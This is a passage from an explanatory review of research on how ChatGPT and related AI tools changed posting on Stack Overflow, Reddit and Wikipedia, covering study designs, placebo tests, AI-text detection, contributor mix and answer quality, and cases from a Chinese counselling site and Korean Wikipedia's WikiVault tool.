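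Han and colleagues had no comparison site, so the 80% includes the effects of both chatbots and everything else that has changed since 2022, such as the strike and the site's changing rules about AI. It does show that the earlier decline can't account for most of the fall in posting.

### Closed questions and hostile treatment

Many programmers blame the site itself. Members can close a question that they consider a duplicate, too broad or a matter of opinion, and newcomers often find this unfriendly. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no reply or were voted down without explanation.

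Poor treatment of newcomers may well be one reason for the decline before 2022, in which case the calculations above already include its effect. It could explain the rest of the fall only if members had started treating newcomers much worse at the end of 2022. Mathematics Stack Exchange, MathOverflow and the Russian Stack Overflow use the same voting and closing system, but posting didn't fall as sharply on any of them.

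The differences between topics also count against this explanation, since it is hard to see why members would have become ruder to people asking about Python but not to people asking about Azure. Burtch and colleagues found the largest falls in questions about self-contained coding, such as Python, CSS and SQL. Questions about Docker, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's cloud services fell much less. *Inside the Decline of Stack Exchange*, published in the business newsletter The Diff, also found that the number of questions about cloud hosting was roughly flat year on year. It suggests two reasons: these products had changed since ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, and problems with them often depend on the details of one company's systems.

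But hostility may have made the effect of chatbots larger. Before ChatGPT, a beginner whose question was likely to be closed had few other places to ask it. ChatGPT always replied and never downvoted anyone. If so, some people left because of both, and their departure can't be divided into a percentage for each cause. A friendlier site might have lost fewer people, though the studies above don't measure how many fewer.

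### Coding assistants inside editors

Programmers can also get help from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside the editor as they type. It went on general sale in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Burtch and colleagues list it among the tools people might use instead of a forum, and they cite an experiment in which programmers with Copilot finished a task 55% faster. They don't estimate Copilot's effect separately.

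Copilot can't explain much of the initial fall. If it had replaced many questions, Stack Overflow would have started to fall behind the comparison sites in the summer or autumn of 2022. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting on the five sites followed similar trends until ChatGPT's release, and that the gap opened a couple of months later. Copilot may have contributed to the gap later, as more people began to use it.

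Coding assistants probably matter much more for the later years. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, as summarised by PPC Land, 84% of respondents used AI tools in their development work, up from 76% a year earlier, and 51% of professional developers used them every day. About half of the professionals were using AI agents or planning to. An agent can read an error message, change the code and run it again, so the programmer may never have to put the problem into words. The largest yearly fall in questions, 73%, came in 2025. Assistants and agents could account for most of it, but the yearly totals don't separate their effect from that of chatbots in a browser. Assistants and agents also run on language models, so any fall they caused would still be due to generative AI, though not to ChatGPT.

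In the 2026 survey, most respondents said they visited Stack Overflow less often for simple questions, and nearly 30% said they contributed less than before. A small group said they visited more often, to check answers from AI.

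## Whether posting fell on Reddit and Wikipedia

Chatbots have done much less damage to Reddit and Wikipedia than to Stack Overflow. People kept asking for practical advice on Reddit after ChatGPT's release, and the number of posts changed about as much as it had in earlier years. Wikipedia has lost readers since 2022, but researchers have found no clear sign that chatbots sped up the decline in volunteer edits, which began around 2007. The changes on both sites are small enough that ordinary shifts in popularity could hide them or be mistaken for them, so the results depend heavily on the comparison researchers choose.

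### Posts asking for practical advice

Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 informational subreddits, such as r/personalfinance, r/AskDocs, r/techsupport and r/learnpython, with 90 hobby subreddits, which a chatbot can replace less easily. They sorted the subreddits before looking at how posting had changed, and kept only those that existed by December 2017 and usually had at least 100 posts a month.

The study counted posts from December 2022 to May 2023 and from the same six months a year earlier. Its difference-in-differences equation is almost the same as the one del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used for Stack Overflow, with subreddits in place of sites and months in place of weeks. Every subreddit has equal weight, so the result describes a typical informational subreddit, not the total number of posts. Posting in the informational subreddits rose by an estimated 5.1% (0.050 log points) relative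 to the hobby subreddits. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.4% fall to a 14% rise, so the data are compatible with no change but not with a large fall.

Ibrahim and Zaki calculated beforehand that a study of this size would reliably detect only falls of about 14% or more. They could rule out falls much smaller than that because their estimate came out above zero. The estimate doesn't depend on any single subreddit, since leaving each one out in turn gives rises of 4–7%. The 40% of subreddits they had used to develop their method showed no change, while the other 60% showed a rise of 9%.

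### What the method finds when nothing happened

Ibrahim and Zaki checked whether the two groups were already drifting apart by repeating the analysis at 66 earlier placebo dates. For example, they compared December 2017 to May 2018 with December 2018 to May 2019, as if a chatbot had arrived in between. Because ChatGPT did not exist yet, any effect estimated at these dates is drift.

They did this for two other groups. Support subreddits, such as r/GriefSupport and r/relationship_advice, are for people who want someone to listen. Curiosity subreddits, such as r/explainlikeimfive and r/tipofmytongue, are for questions people ask for fun. The table shows each group's change in posts compared with the hobby subreddits.

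| Subreddits | After ChatGPT's release | Average at the 66 placebo dates | Lowest and highest placebo estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational (26) | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12% to +10% |
| Support (29) | −1.8% | +11% | −17% to +27% |
| Curiosity (6) | −18.3% | −17.9% | −25% to −10% |

Posting in the curiosity subreddits had been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years before the release, and the release made no visible difference to that rate. These subreddits should be among the first to lose posts to chatbots, which can explain things in simple terms as well as most strangers can. Their posts did fall by 18.3% after the release, with a p-value of 0.002, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. But the earlier decline could account for that fall, and all 66 placebo estimates were negative too. With only six subreddits, though, the researchers could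 have missed an extra fall of up to about 9%.

The placebo estimates for the informational subreddits centre on zero, so these subreddits pass the test on average. But the estimates vary a good deal from year to year, so an unusually good year could in principle mask a real fall. An 8% fall would look like a 5.1% rise only if these subreddits had gained about 14% relative to the hobby subreddits for other reasons, and their highest placebo estimate was 10%. A real fall of 3% would be much harder to exclude on this basis. The 66 dates also provide less evidence than 66 independent tests would, because windows a month apart share ten of their twelve months.

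The support subreddits are harder to interpret. They had been growing by 11% a year on average and then shrank by 1.8%, which could mean that chatbots stopped their growth. Researchers have made opposite predictions about these communities. They may be protected because people go there for recognition from other people, or they may be the first to shrink because people find it easier to confide in a machine that doesn't judge them. Ibrahim and Zaki don't take a side, because the placebo estimates vary so widely that a sudden halt in growth wouldn't be unusual.

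### Other estimates for Reddit

Gao and Hahn (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on People's Engagement with Online Advice Communities*, studied subreddits where people ask for advice on matters such as relationships, careers and health. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, the study found that posting in 17 subreddits fell by 0.227 posts a day for every 10,000 members, or 8.3% of the average of 2.742. The National University of Singapore describes what appears to be an earlier stage of the same project, covering 20 subreddits, in which both posts and comments fell. Posts fell less in the health subreddits than in the others, but comments fell more.

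Gao and Hahn compared the subreddits with themselves a year earlier, so a change in the pace of posting between the two winters could distort their estimate. The placebo estimates suggest that posting in informational subreddits often speeds up or slows down by as much as 8%. Membership growth can also distort the estimate, because they measured posts per member. If a subreddit's membership grows by 9% and the total number of posts stays the same, the rate falls by 8.3%. The comparison with the previous year corrects for this only if membership grew equally fast in both years.

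Burtch and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for Reddit, matching Stack Overflow's topics to subreddits about the same programming languages and tools. They found no fall in posting in any subreddit they had data for, which excluded those about JavaScript, jQuery and Django. They attribute this to what they call social fabric, meaning that programmers on Reddit know each other better and come partly for the company. The explanation fits the results, but they didn't measure how close the members were, and their data end in March 2023, when many programmers had not yet tried a chatbot.

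Koonchanok (2026), in *Do Students Still Ask Each Other?*, studied subreddits about the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Students' requests for explanations did not fall immediately after ChatGPT's release, even though a chatbot can explain practice questions. Requests for strategy advice grew faster than before. Koonchanok fitted an interrupted time series without a comparison group, so something else that changed how students prepared in those months could have caused the faster growth.

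| Study | Subreddits | Compared with | Change after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 26 informational | 90 hobby subreddits | 5.1% more posts (3.4% fewer to 14% more) |
| Gao and Hahn | 17 for advice | The same subreddits a year earlier | 8.3% fewer posts per member |
| Burtch and colleagues | Programming topics | The same subreddits a year earlier | No detectable change |
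| Koonchanok | SAT preparation | Their own earlier trend | No immediate fall in requests for explanations; faster growth in strategy questions |

Gao and Hahn's is the only one of these studies that found a fall, and it is small enough to be drift.

### Why drift can't explain Stack Overflow

Ibrahim and Zaki argue that drift could have produced any of the published estimates, including those for Stack Overflow. In their worst placebo window, the curiosity subreddits lost 25% in a year compared with the hobby subreddits, as large a fall as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found on Stack Overflow by April 2023.

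This warning is fair for a single estimate made a few months after an event. It applies less to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues than to the others, because their comparison sites covered the same weeks and had followed the same trends as Stack Overflow before the release.

The argument fails for what happened later. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by 92%. A community that lost 18% a year, like the curiosity subreddits, would shrink by 45% in three years, or by 57% if it repeated their worst placebo year three times. Han and colleagues estimate that questions were 80% below the earlier trend by late 2025, which already allows for the site's own decline and is a far larger drop than any in the Reddit placebo results.

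Ibrahim and Zaki think that Reddit and Stack Overflow really responded differently. Stack Overflow's stricter rules may send someone to a chatbot with a borderline question that a subreddit would have accepted. On Reddit, people also get the judgment of someone who has been in the same position, such as a tenant who has already fought to get a deposit back. People may also have stopped asking the easiest questions on Reddit years earlier, when search engines started to answer them directly.

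### Whether AI-written posts hide a fall

Ibrahim and Zaki also calculated how many AI-written posts it would take to hide a fall in human-written posts. At the lower end of their confidence interval, an informational subreddit has 96.6 posts for every 100 it would have had without ChatGPT. If human-written posts had fallen by 8.3%, as Gao and Hahn estimate, they would make up 91.7 of those 96.6, and AI would have written the other 4.9, or 5.1% of the total. So the share of AI-written posts would have to rise by about 5.1 percentage points more in informational subreddits than in hobby subreddits.

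To see whether it did, they sampled posts from January 2021 to November 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and from January 2024 to November 2025. They ran 274,411 of the posts through Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that scores how closely a text's wording matches what a language model would be likely to write. They averaged the scores for each subreddit, without labeling any post as human or AI, and compared how the averages changed in the two groups of subreddits. If the detector always scores some writers too high, the error is the same in both periods and cancels out.

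The average score in informational subreddits rose by 0.053 points compared with hobby subreddits. To convert this into a share of posts, the researchers had four language models write posts to match 300 real ones. The models' posts scored 1.56 to 2.48 points higher than people's. Dividing 0.053 by these figures gives an extra 2.1–3.4% of posts, below the 5.1% needed.

This makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that AI-written posts hide a fall of 8%. With three of the four models, the uncertainty around the estimate reaches 5.4–6.5%. The detector also can't score posts shorter than 200 characters. The method measures only the difference between the two groups, not how much of Reddit is AI-written, because AI-written posts that arrived equally in both would cancel out. The scores fell in both groups, but they fell further in the hobby subreddits, which produced the relative rise. Ibrahim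 and Zaki found no relative rise in comments either, but detectors are much worse at recognising AI-written comments than posts.

### Reddit in 2024 and 2025

The first six months after ChatGPT's release were early in its adoption, so Ibrahim and Zaki also compared January 2021 to November 2022 with January 2024 to November 2025. Posts in informational subreddits rose by 24% relative to hobby subreddits. Informational subreddits had also gained about 10% in the only earlier period of the same length that they could test. Adjusting for that gain leaves a rise of 13%.

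AI-written posts and new visitors from search engines would together have had to add about a third to the total to turn an 8.3% fall in people's posts into a 24% rise. Ibrahim and Zaki think an addition that large is hard to reconcile with the detector results. But the informational subreddits' lead over the hobby subreddits peaked at about 43% in early 2024 and then shrank towards zero during 2025, so an average over the two years can't show whether posting had started to fall by the end.

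Part of the rise may be due to Google's licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 or to AI Overviews, the AI search summaries Google introduced across the United States that May. The lead over the hobby subreddits peaked after the deal and before the summaries arrived, so the summaries can't have caused the peak.

Google's AI summaries may still have brought people to Reddit. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, used a Google rule that bars the summaries from citing adult content, although adult subreddits still appear in ordinary search results. They compared 70,683 general subreddits with 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025, before and after Google extended the summaries to six more countries on 15 August 2024. Daily comments in an average general subreddit rose from 105.4 to 114.5, while those in an average adult subreddit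 fell from 32.3 to 28.8. The relative gain was 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0% of the earlier level in general subreddits. The number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

The 12% estimate compares absolute changes. Comparing percentage changes in the same four averages gives a gain of 22%. More than a quarter of the 12% comes from the fall in adult subreddits, so anything else that hurt them that year would count as a benefit of the summaries. By either measure, the summaries don't seem to have driven people away from Reddit.

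Zhang and colleagues found no clear change in the number of posts, so the newcomers mostly joined discussions that others had started. Subreddits about opinions and experiences gained 2.3 times as many extra comments as those about facts, which fits the idea that a summary can answer a factual question but can only point people to a discussion. This advantage disappeared after Google released AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. People can ask AI Mode follow-up questions, so they have less reason to read the thread.

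### Wikipedia's readers

Search results affect Wikipedia in the opposite way to Reddit, because a reader who wants a date or a definition can often get it from the summary without opening the article. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, reported that people were opening roughly 8% fewer pages than in the same months of 2024. It blamed chatbots and search engines that answer questions using Wikipedia's articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*. The Foundation also thinks people are turning to social media for information.

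The 8% figure depends on separating human page views from bot traffic. According to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*, the Foundation saw unusually high traffic around May 2025 that looked human, and found that it came from bots built to evade detection. The fall appeared after the Foundation updated its detection system and reclassified the traffic from March to August. In its own analysis of page views, Pew Research Center (2026) also excluded any article whose readers almost all used phones or almost all used computers, since either pattern suggests bots. By Pew's count, bots opened more than 88 billion pages in 2025, while people have opened about 185 billion a year on average over the past decade.

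The 8% is hard to update because volunteers reported another jump in traffic on the Foundation's bug tracker, in a report titled *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025*. The jump affected Wikipedias in languages that use the Latin alphabet. One volunteer complained that it was making the statistics unreliable, and another that the figures for January 2026 were even worse. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, cites an independent estimate from the analytics company Similarweb that Wikipedia lost 23% of its monthly visits between 2022 and 2025, or about 8% a year, though a visit can include several page views. The article argues that AI summaries are probably not the main cause and attributes the loss to a change of habits among younger people, who scroll through short fragments instead of searching for articles.

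Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared the same Wikipedia articles in different languages to isolate the effect of the summaries. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024. The German and French editions have mostly European readers, who didn't get the summaries by default until 2025. The researchers used monthly counts of visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024.

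Among about 500,000 Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and German, the average English article had 4,222 search visits a month before May 2024 and 3,559 afterwards. It kept 84.3% of its visits, while the average German article kept 89.2%. English search visits therefore fell about 5.5% relative to German (1 − 0.843/0.892) and 4.8% relative to French. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

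The effect on readers who saw the summaries must have been larger, because most readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States. If American readers accounted for the entire fall, their search visits would have dropped by 12–14%, but that is probably too high, since Google extended the summaries to Britain and India in August 2024. The estimate also assumes that English, German and French readers have similar seasonal habits, because the months before and after the change cover different parts of the year. In Ibrahim and Zaki's Reddit data, comparing unmatched months would have biased one comparison by about 4%, nearly as much as the whole effect estimated here. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google disputes the use of search visits as a measure.

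Chatbots may have affected readership before the summaries existed. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5, the model behind early ChatGPT, write an encyclopedia article for each of 2,206 popular, recently created Wikipedia pages, and measured how similar each article was to the real page. If ChatGPT replaces Wikipedia anywhere, it should be on the pages it can imitate well. They then compared page views for the more similar half and the less similar half from December 2021 to November 2023.

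After ChatGPT's release, monthly views of similar articles in their first six months fell by about 29,000 relative to those of dissimilar articles. Views of similar articles stayed about the same, while views of dissimilar articles rose. ChatGPT may have held back a rise that similar articles would otherwise have shared. Or 2023 may have brought more popular new topics that were missing from the model's training data, which ended in September 2021. An article on a later event would probably have counted as dissimilar. The two groups moved in parallel before the release, which makes the first explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out the second.

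Studies of Wikipedia as a whole have found less of a decline. An earlier study by Reeves and two colleagues, using data up to January 2024, found no significant drop in overall activity after ChatGPT's release. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) extends the page-view data to 2025 and reports a slight decline in views of some scientific categories since 2024. Views of the best articles in German, French and Spanish also fell, most sharply in Spanish. The paper has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of chatbots from that of other changes over the same period.

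### Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia editing had been falling long before chatbots. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) examined English Wikipedia from its start in January 2001 to July 2025, excluding known bots and anonymous editors. Monthly edits peaked around 2007. Since then, edits to articles have fallen by 55% and the number of people editing articles by 69%, so the remaining editors make more edits each on average. Edits to the pages where editors discuss the site's rules have fallen further, by 78%.

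The researchers then tested whether ChatGPT's release changed these trends, using article editing as the comparison group. Edits to the pages that set out Wikipedia's rules and policies immediately fell by 22% compared with edits to articles, and edits to the pages for discussing those rules and policies fell by 25%. These drops are surprising because editors were about to begin a long argument over AI that ended in the ban of March 2026. Edits to the discussion pages of individual articles rose by 11%. The researchers found no lasting change in the trend of edits to any of these pages.

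The method can't detect a fall in article editing, because article editing is the comparison group. If ChatGPT had reduced all editing equally, the estimates would be zero. The test for lasting changes is also weak, because monthly changes in editing are so noisy that it could miss a modest shift.

Lyu and colleagues estimate that edits to new Wikipedia articles that ChatGPT could imitate well fell by about seven a month relative to edits to dissimilar articles. As with views, this was because edits to the dissimilar articles increased. The standard error is nearly four, so the difference may be chance, and it disappears for articles more than ten months old.

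Editors may respond more slowly than readers. The Wikimedia Foundation warns that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers, because editors start out as readers, and fewer donations. In the introduction to its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) calls the loss of page views and of visitors from Google structural rather than temporary. If the warning is right, the number of newcomers should fall first. Reeves and colleagues found that the number of first-month editors working on articles was still falling, while the number writing on article discussion pages had risen since early 2022. After ChatGPT's release, newcomers on discussion pages increased by 44% relative to newcomers editing articles. Some of that increase may come from fewer people starting to edit articles rather than more people joining the discussions, and this comparison can't separate the two.

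## Who still contributes, and whether posts got better or worse

After ChatGPT's release, beginners and experts both posted less on Stack Overflow, and the remaining questions were slightly longer and harder. Researchers disagree about whether the answers got worse. Most of their data end in 2023, and their results depend on how they group users and on which questions people still asked. A Chinese counselling site and Korean Wikipedia have since built AI into their sites, which shows what members do when AI is part of the community.

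### Newcomers and experts

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts on Stack Overflow by how many posts the user had already written. They compared each group with the equivalent group on the two mathematics sites and the Russian Stack Overflow. They left out the Chinese site because they had no user histories for it.

| Author's earlier posts | Posts a week before ChatGPT | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
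| None | 9,500 | 8% |
| 1–10 | almost 20,000 | 22% |
| 11–100 | 17,500 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 16,000 | 15% |

The two most experienced groups cut back on answers more than on questions. The researchers suggest this was because answering brought less recognition once fewer programmers were reading. If these falls are applied to the weekly figures, first-time posters' share of all posts rises from about 15% to 17% and the most experienced group's share from 25% to 26%, so the mix of authors hardly changed.

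Burtch and colleagues, by contrast, found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose after the release, which suggests that newer members were leaving. *Engagement or Entanglement*, a study of a leading question-and-answer site, also reports fewer questions and answers from members with less expertise. Burtch's result and the earlier finding can both be right, because someone who opened an account in 2015 and first posted in 2023 is a newcomer by number of posts but not by account age. Burtch and colleagues also looked only at who asked questions, while experienced members mainly cut back on answering.

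Shorakaei and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Kim and colleagues, found that newcomers to Reddit communities posted more in subreddits about factual topics, where a chatbot can help someone write a post. Expert members posted less in some subreddits with many loyal members. A subreddit could therefore keep its monthly number of posts while some of its most knowledgeable members contribute less.

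### Whether askers became answerers

Kim and colleagues followed 926,739 people who posted on Stack Overflow in the year before ChatGPT's release, and compared that year with the next. They sorted people by their posts in the first year. The 95% with fewer than ten posts counted as low-activity. Among the rest, people whose posts were at least 80% questions were consumers, those whose posts were at least 80% answers were producers, and everyone else was a hybrid user.

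Each cell in the table shows the estimated level at the start of the first year and, in brackets, the sudden change at the release.

| Group | People | Answers a week per person answering | Similarity to a chatbot's answer | Share of answers that askers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 11,324 | 1.10 (+0.18) | 0.56 (+0.018) | 34% (−2.0 points) |
| Producers | 20,650 | 3.76 (−0.22) | 0.62 (−0.001) | 40% (+2.3 points) |
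| Hybrid users | 11,383 | 1.62 (+0.10) | 0.59 (+0.019) | 29% (−1.5 points) |
| Low-activity | 883,382 | 1.18 (+0.15) | 0.57 (+0.017) | 17% (+5.3 points) |

Right after the release, consumers asked about 3% fewer questions per person and wrote 16% more answers. Producers asked about as many questions as before but wrote 6% fewer answers, and by the end of the year their number of answers was roughly a quarter below the earlier trend. Kim and colleagues conclude that consumers shifted from asking to answering.

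However, each week's average covers only the people who posted that week, so it doesn't show how many had stopped. Of the 11,324 consumers, 7,308 answered at least one question in the year before the release, and only 3,413 did in the year after. The 2,802 who answered in both years averaged 2.77 answers in the first and 2.75 in the second. The 4,506 who stopped had averaged 1.83, and the 611 who started averaged 2.36. Multiplying these out gives about 16,000 answers in the first year and 9,100 in the second, a drop of over 40%. The average rose mainly because the less active answerers left.

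Sorting people by their activity in the year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can also create changes that ChatGPT didn't cause. Suppose a programmer usually asks and answers equally often, but in that year she happens to ask nine questions and answer one. She counts as a consumer, and if she then returns to her usual habits, she will look like a consumer who has started answering. For the same reason, producers will tend to answer less in the following year. The sorting year ended the day before the release, so these shifts would appear at the same time as any effect of ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues got similar results with other cut-offs, but those have the same problem. Sorting people by an earlier year and looking for a jump at the end of it would show how large the shift is without ChatGPT.

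### What similarity to a chatbot can prove

Kim and colleagues also tested whether members' answers had become more like a chatbot's. They had GPT-3.5 answer 54,575 randomly chosen questions and used a second model to score how close each member's answer was in meaning to GPT-3.5's. Similarity rose at the release for every group except producers, who may have been more likely to obey the site's new ban on AI-written answers.

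The rise is consistent with people using chatbots but doesn't prove that they were. Producers' answers were the closest to GPT-3.5's both before and after the release, probably because good answers to the same question have a lot in common. One of the five closest matches explains that the letters NC in the name of a Windows message stand for "non-client", which any correct answer would have to include. A chatbot's answer may get a low score if someone has heavily rewritten it. The averages also don't show whether a few people are pasting whole answers or many are borrowing a little.

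Askers accepted a smaller share of consumers' answers after the release, and the share kept falling. Kim and colleagues tested three possible reasons. They found that consumers hadn't moved to harder questions any more than producers had, weren't answering more questions that never got an accepted answer, and faced fewer competing answers than before. The researchers suggest that the answers may have contained more mistakes, or that askers had come to prefer established members. Mistakes are plausible, since Kabir and colleagues (2024) found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions.

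The low-activity group doesn't fit the first explanation very well. Its answers became more like a chatbot's by almost the same amount, yet askers accepted about 23% of them after the release, up from 17%. Chatbots may have helped people who would otherwise have written poor answers, or the weakest answerers may have left.

Producers were also the most likely to ask about new subjects. In the year after the release, 3.3% of their questions had a topic label that hadn't existed before, compared with 1.9% of consumers' questions. Kim and colleagues compare the groups only after the release, so these figures don't show whether chatbots widened the gap.

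### Votes, length and difficulty

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used votes to measure quality. They counted a post as good if it had more upvotes than downvotes after five weeks, bad if it had fewer, and neutral if the two were equal. The shares of good, bad and neutral answers didn't change after the release. Good questions briefly became more common and neutral ones less common, perhaps because people were asking about new subjects such as language models. The researchers also compared votes per post with those on the other sites and found no effect.

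Burtch and colleagues, however, found that answers became more likely to have a negative score. They compared answers to the same question and left out answers that nobody had voted on. Their comparison can use only questions answered both before and after the release, which may not be typical. In his talk, Burtch attributed the rise to a shrinking crowd. He reported that the effect disappears when the researchers compare each member's answers with that member's earlier ones.

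This suggests that the mix of people answering changed, not that members started writing worse answers. For example, suppose 5% of regular members' answers get a negative score, and 15% of occasional members' answers do. If regulars write 60 of every 100 answers, 9 get a negative score. If regulars write only 40, 11 do, although nobody's answers have changed. Chatbots could still be part of the cause, because people who started answering only because ChatGPT made it possible have no earlier answers to compare.

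*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* uses about six million posts to compare length and difficulty in the 12 months around the release with the 12 months before. Six months after the release, questions were longer by 6% of a standard deviation and answers by 5%. These changes are small, since 6% of a standard deviation would move a typical question from the middle of the range to about the 52nd percentile. On the same scale, the code examples in posts about Python grew by 21%, and questions about Java became 11% harder.

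The difficulty scores come from a model trained on programming questions already rated at one of three difficulty levels. Kim and colleagues trained a similar model on puzzles from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. Such models may miss questions that are hard for other reasons, such as those about one company's cloud setup. Burtch and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of words with at least six letters, which also rose. Han and colleagues, whose data run to 2025, found that easy questions on common subjects disappeared first, while harder and rarer ones persisted.

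Answers can get longer on average even if people write shorter ones with a chatbot. According to the University of Florida, Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu found that Stack Overflow members who used AI tools posted almost 17% more answers a day than those who didn't, and that their answers were easier to read and about 23% shorter. Members who relied on the tools too heavily participated less.

### How a different mix of questions changes every measure

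When people take their easy questions to chatbots, the average post on a site changes even if people write exactly as they did before. The invented site from the economic models had 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and it lost 45 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones. In this example, each question gets one answer, and the two types differ as follows.

| | Easy question | Hard question | Average before | Average after |
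|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 80 | 160 | 112 | 136 |
| Chance of a positive score | 20% | 50% | 32% | 41% |
| Chance that the asker accepts the answer | 60% | 30% | 48% | 39% |
| Share of questions rated hard | 0% | 100% | 40% | 70% |

Three of the measures rise and acceptance falls, although no individual question or answer has got better or worse. Researchers studying this site would find an improvement if they measured votes and a decline if they measured acceptance.

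The measures can also disagree because one person decides whether to accept an answer while many people vote on it, and because a chatbot can make a post longer without making it more useful. The difficulty of a question doesn't measure the quality of its replies. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing similar questions from before and after the release, but they first need a reliable way to identify them.

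There is good evidence that questions became harder on average, but not that answers generally got worse. Votes didn't change, and acceptance fell only for some groups.

### AI replies on a counselling site

In February 2023 one of China's largest online counselling sites added a chatbot that replies to patients' public posts. *Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (Zhang, Zheng and Yan, 2026) examines how the human counsellors responded. The site has about 42,000 licensed counsellors, who reply to public posts for free and charge for private consultations. The chatbot replied only in Thoughts, one of the site's two public forums, where it wrote nearly 100 times as many replies a week as the average counsellor.

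The researchers matched 492 counsellors with 492 similar ones on a rival site that had no chatbot, compared 1,663 counsellors with the same people a year earlier, and fitted an interrupted time series. In all three analyses, counsellors replied more often in Thoughts after the launch. The increase was small in absolute terms. The average counsellor replied there only about four times a year, and the largest estimate adds roughly one or two replies to that. The replies stayed about the same length but received fewer likes, about one fewer for every ten replies in the comparison with the previous year.

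Patients roughly doubled their posts in Thoughts, and the researchers think this explains most of the extra replies. But patients' posts in the other forum fell by 64%. The study's estimates imply that patients had been writing about 390 posts a week in Thoughts and 690 in the other forum, so Thoughts gained about 420 a week and the other forum lost about 440. By this rough calculation, the chatbot mostly moved patients from one forum to the other.

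Counsellors who had replied for free but never earned money from consultations cut back after the chatbot launched. Those who had earned money but never replied in public began replying. Zhang, Zheng and Yan argue that the chatbot drew away the attention that unpaid helpers value, while counsellors with paying patients had to post more to stay visible. The evidence is thin because the first group had only 42 counsellors, and the second was chosen because its members had never replied, so its replies could only increase.

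The 222 counsellors who replied publicly after the launch gained more new paying patients, and the other 1,441 gained fewer. Counsellors who want more work may both post more and take on more patients, so the posts may not have brought the patients in. The study doesn't measure whether the chatbot's replies helped the people who received them.

### A translation tool on Korean Wikipedia

The counselling site's chatbot posts by itself, but editors on Korean Wikipedia check the AI's work and publish it under their own names. A volunteer editor built an AI tool called WikiVault with support from Wikimedia Korea and released it in spring 2025. It translates English articles into Korean and repairs their links, citations and templates. It can also draft new articles, but editors rarely use it for that. Wikipedia's software labels edits made with the tool, so researchers don't need an AI detector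 to find them.

Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, analysed edits up to 23 February 2026 and interviewed 10 of the 55 editors who had used WikiVault. In about ten months, those 55 editors created 7,607 articles, or 11% of all new articles, and added 27% of all new text with only 0.6% of the edits. Nearly 80% of them had made more than 1,000 edits before they first used the tool. Experience may matter a good deal. Zhou and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Kim and colleagues, found in interviews that experienced Wikipedia editors used AI to take on new topics, while newcomers had AI-assisted edits rejected for breaking the site's guidelines.

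Song and colleagues paired 4,360 of the new articles with articles that editors had created without WikiVault. Both articles in a pair were created in the same week, covered the same broad topic and had an English equivalent. In the week of creation, the chance that someone removed text was 13.6 percentage points higher for the WikiVault articles (95% confidence interval 11.8 to 15.5). The difference fell to 2.0 points the following week and stayed below 1 point after that.

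This is only weak evidence of poor quality. The measure records whether anyone removed any text, but not who did it, why, or how much. One editor reported in an interview usually publishing a translation immediately and reviewing it later, so some of the removals are probably authors correcting their own work. The WikiVault articles were also initially 68% longer than the others, which left more to trim. They were still 65% longer 12 weeks later, so editors can't have removed very much.

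Readers opened the new articles about 30% more often than the paired ones for the first two weeks. The lead then disappeared, and by the twelfth week the WikiVault articles had about half as many views. WikiVault helped existing articles more. In a separate comparison of 1,767 pairs, articles that editors had expanded with the tool were 2.6 times as long as the others four weeks later, relative to the gap before the edit, and had about twice as many views. The estimate for views is very uncertain, ranging from 6% more to nearly four times as many.

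The translations also carried over English Wikipedia's editorial choices. One editor said that calling an athlete "one of the world's best" is acceptable there but breaks Korean Wikipedia's neutrality rule, even with a source. The same editor had seen more people treat the English style as the correct one since the tool arrived. The number of articles with no English equivalent stayed about the same, but 55 users are too few to tell us much about what would happen if most editors adopted the tool.

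The community did not have enough time to check all the translations. One editor counted 3,366 articles still waiting for review. Volunteers formed a team to work through them, but the backlog persisted. On 23 February 2026, the community limited how many times a day each person could use WikiVault. The editor who proposed the limit valued the tool and feared that the backlog would otherwise lead to a complete ban on AI.

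## How much of what people post is AI-written

In 2024 AI wrote perhaps 1–2% of the comments on Reddit, while detectors flagged about a fifth of the answers on Quora and over a third of the articles on the blogging site Medium. By August 2026 about a quarter of webpages contained text that AI had written or edited. These figures are uncertain because chatbots don't reliably mark their text, so most estimates come from detectors, which miss some AI-written posts and wrongly flag some that people wrote.

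### How a detector scores a text

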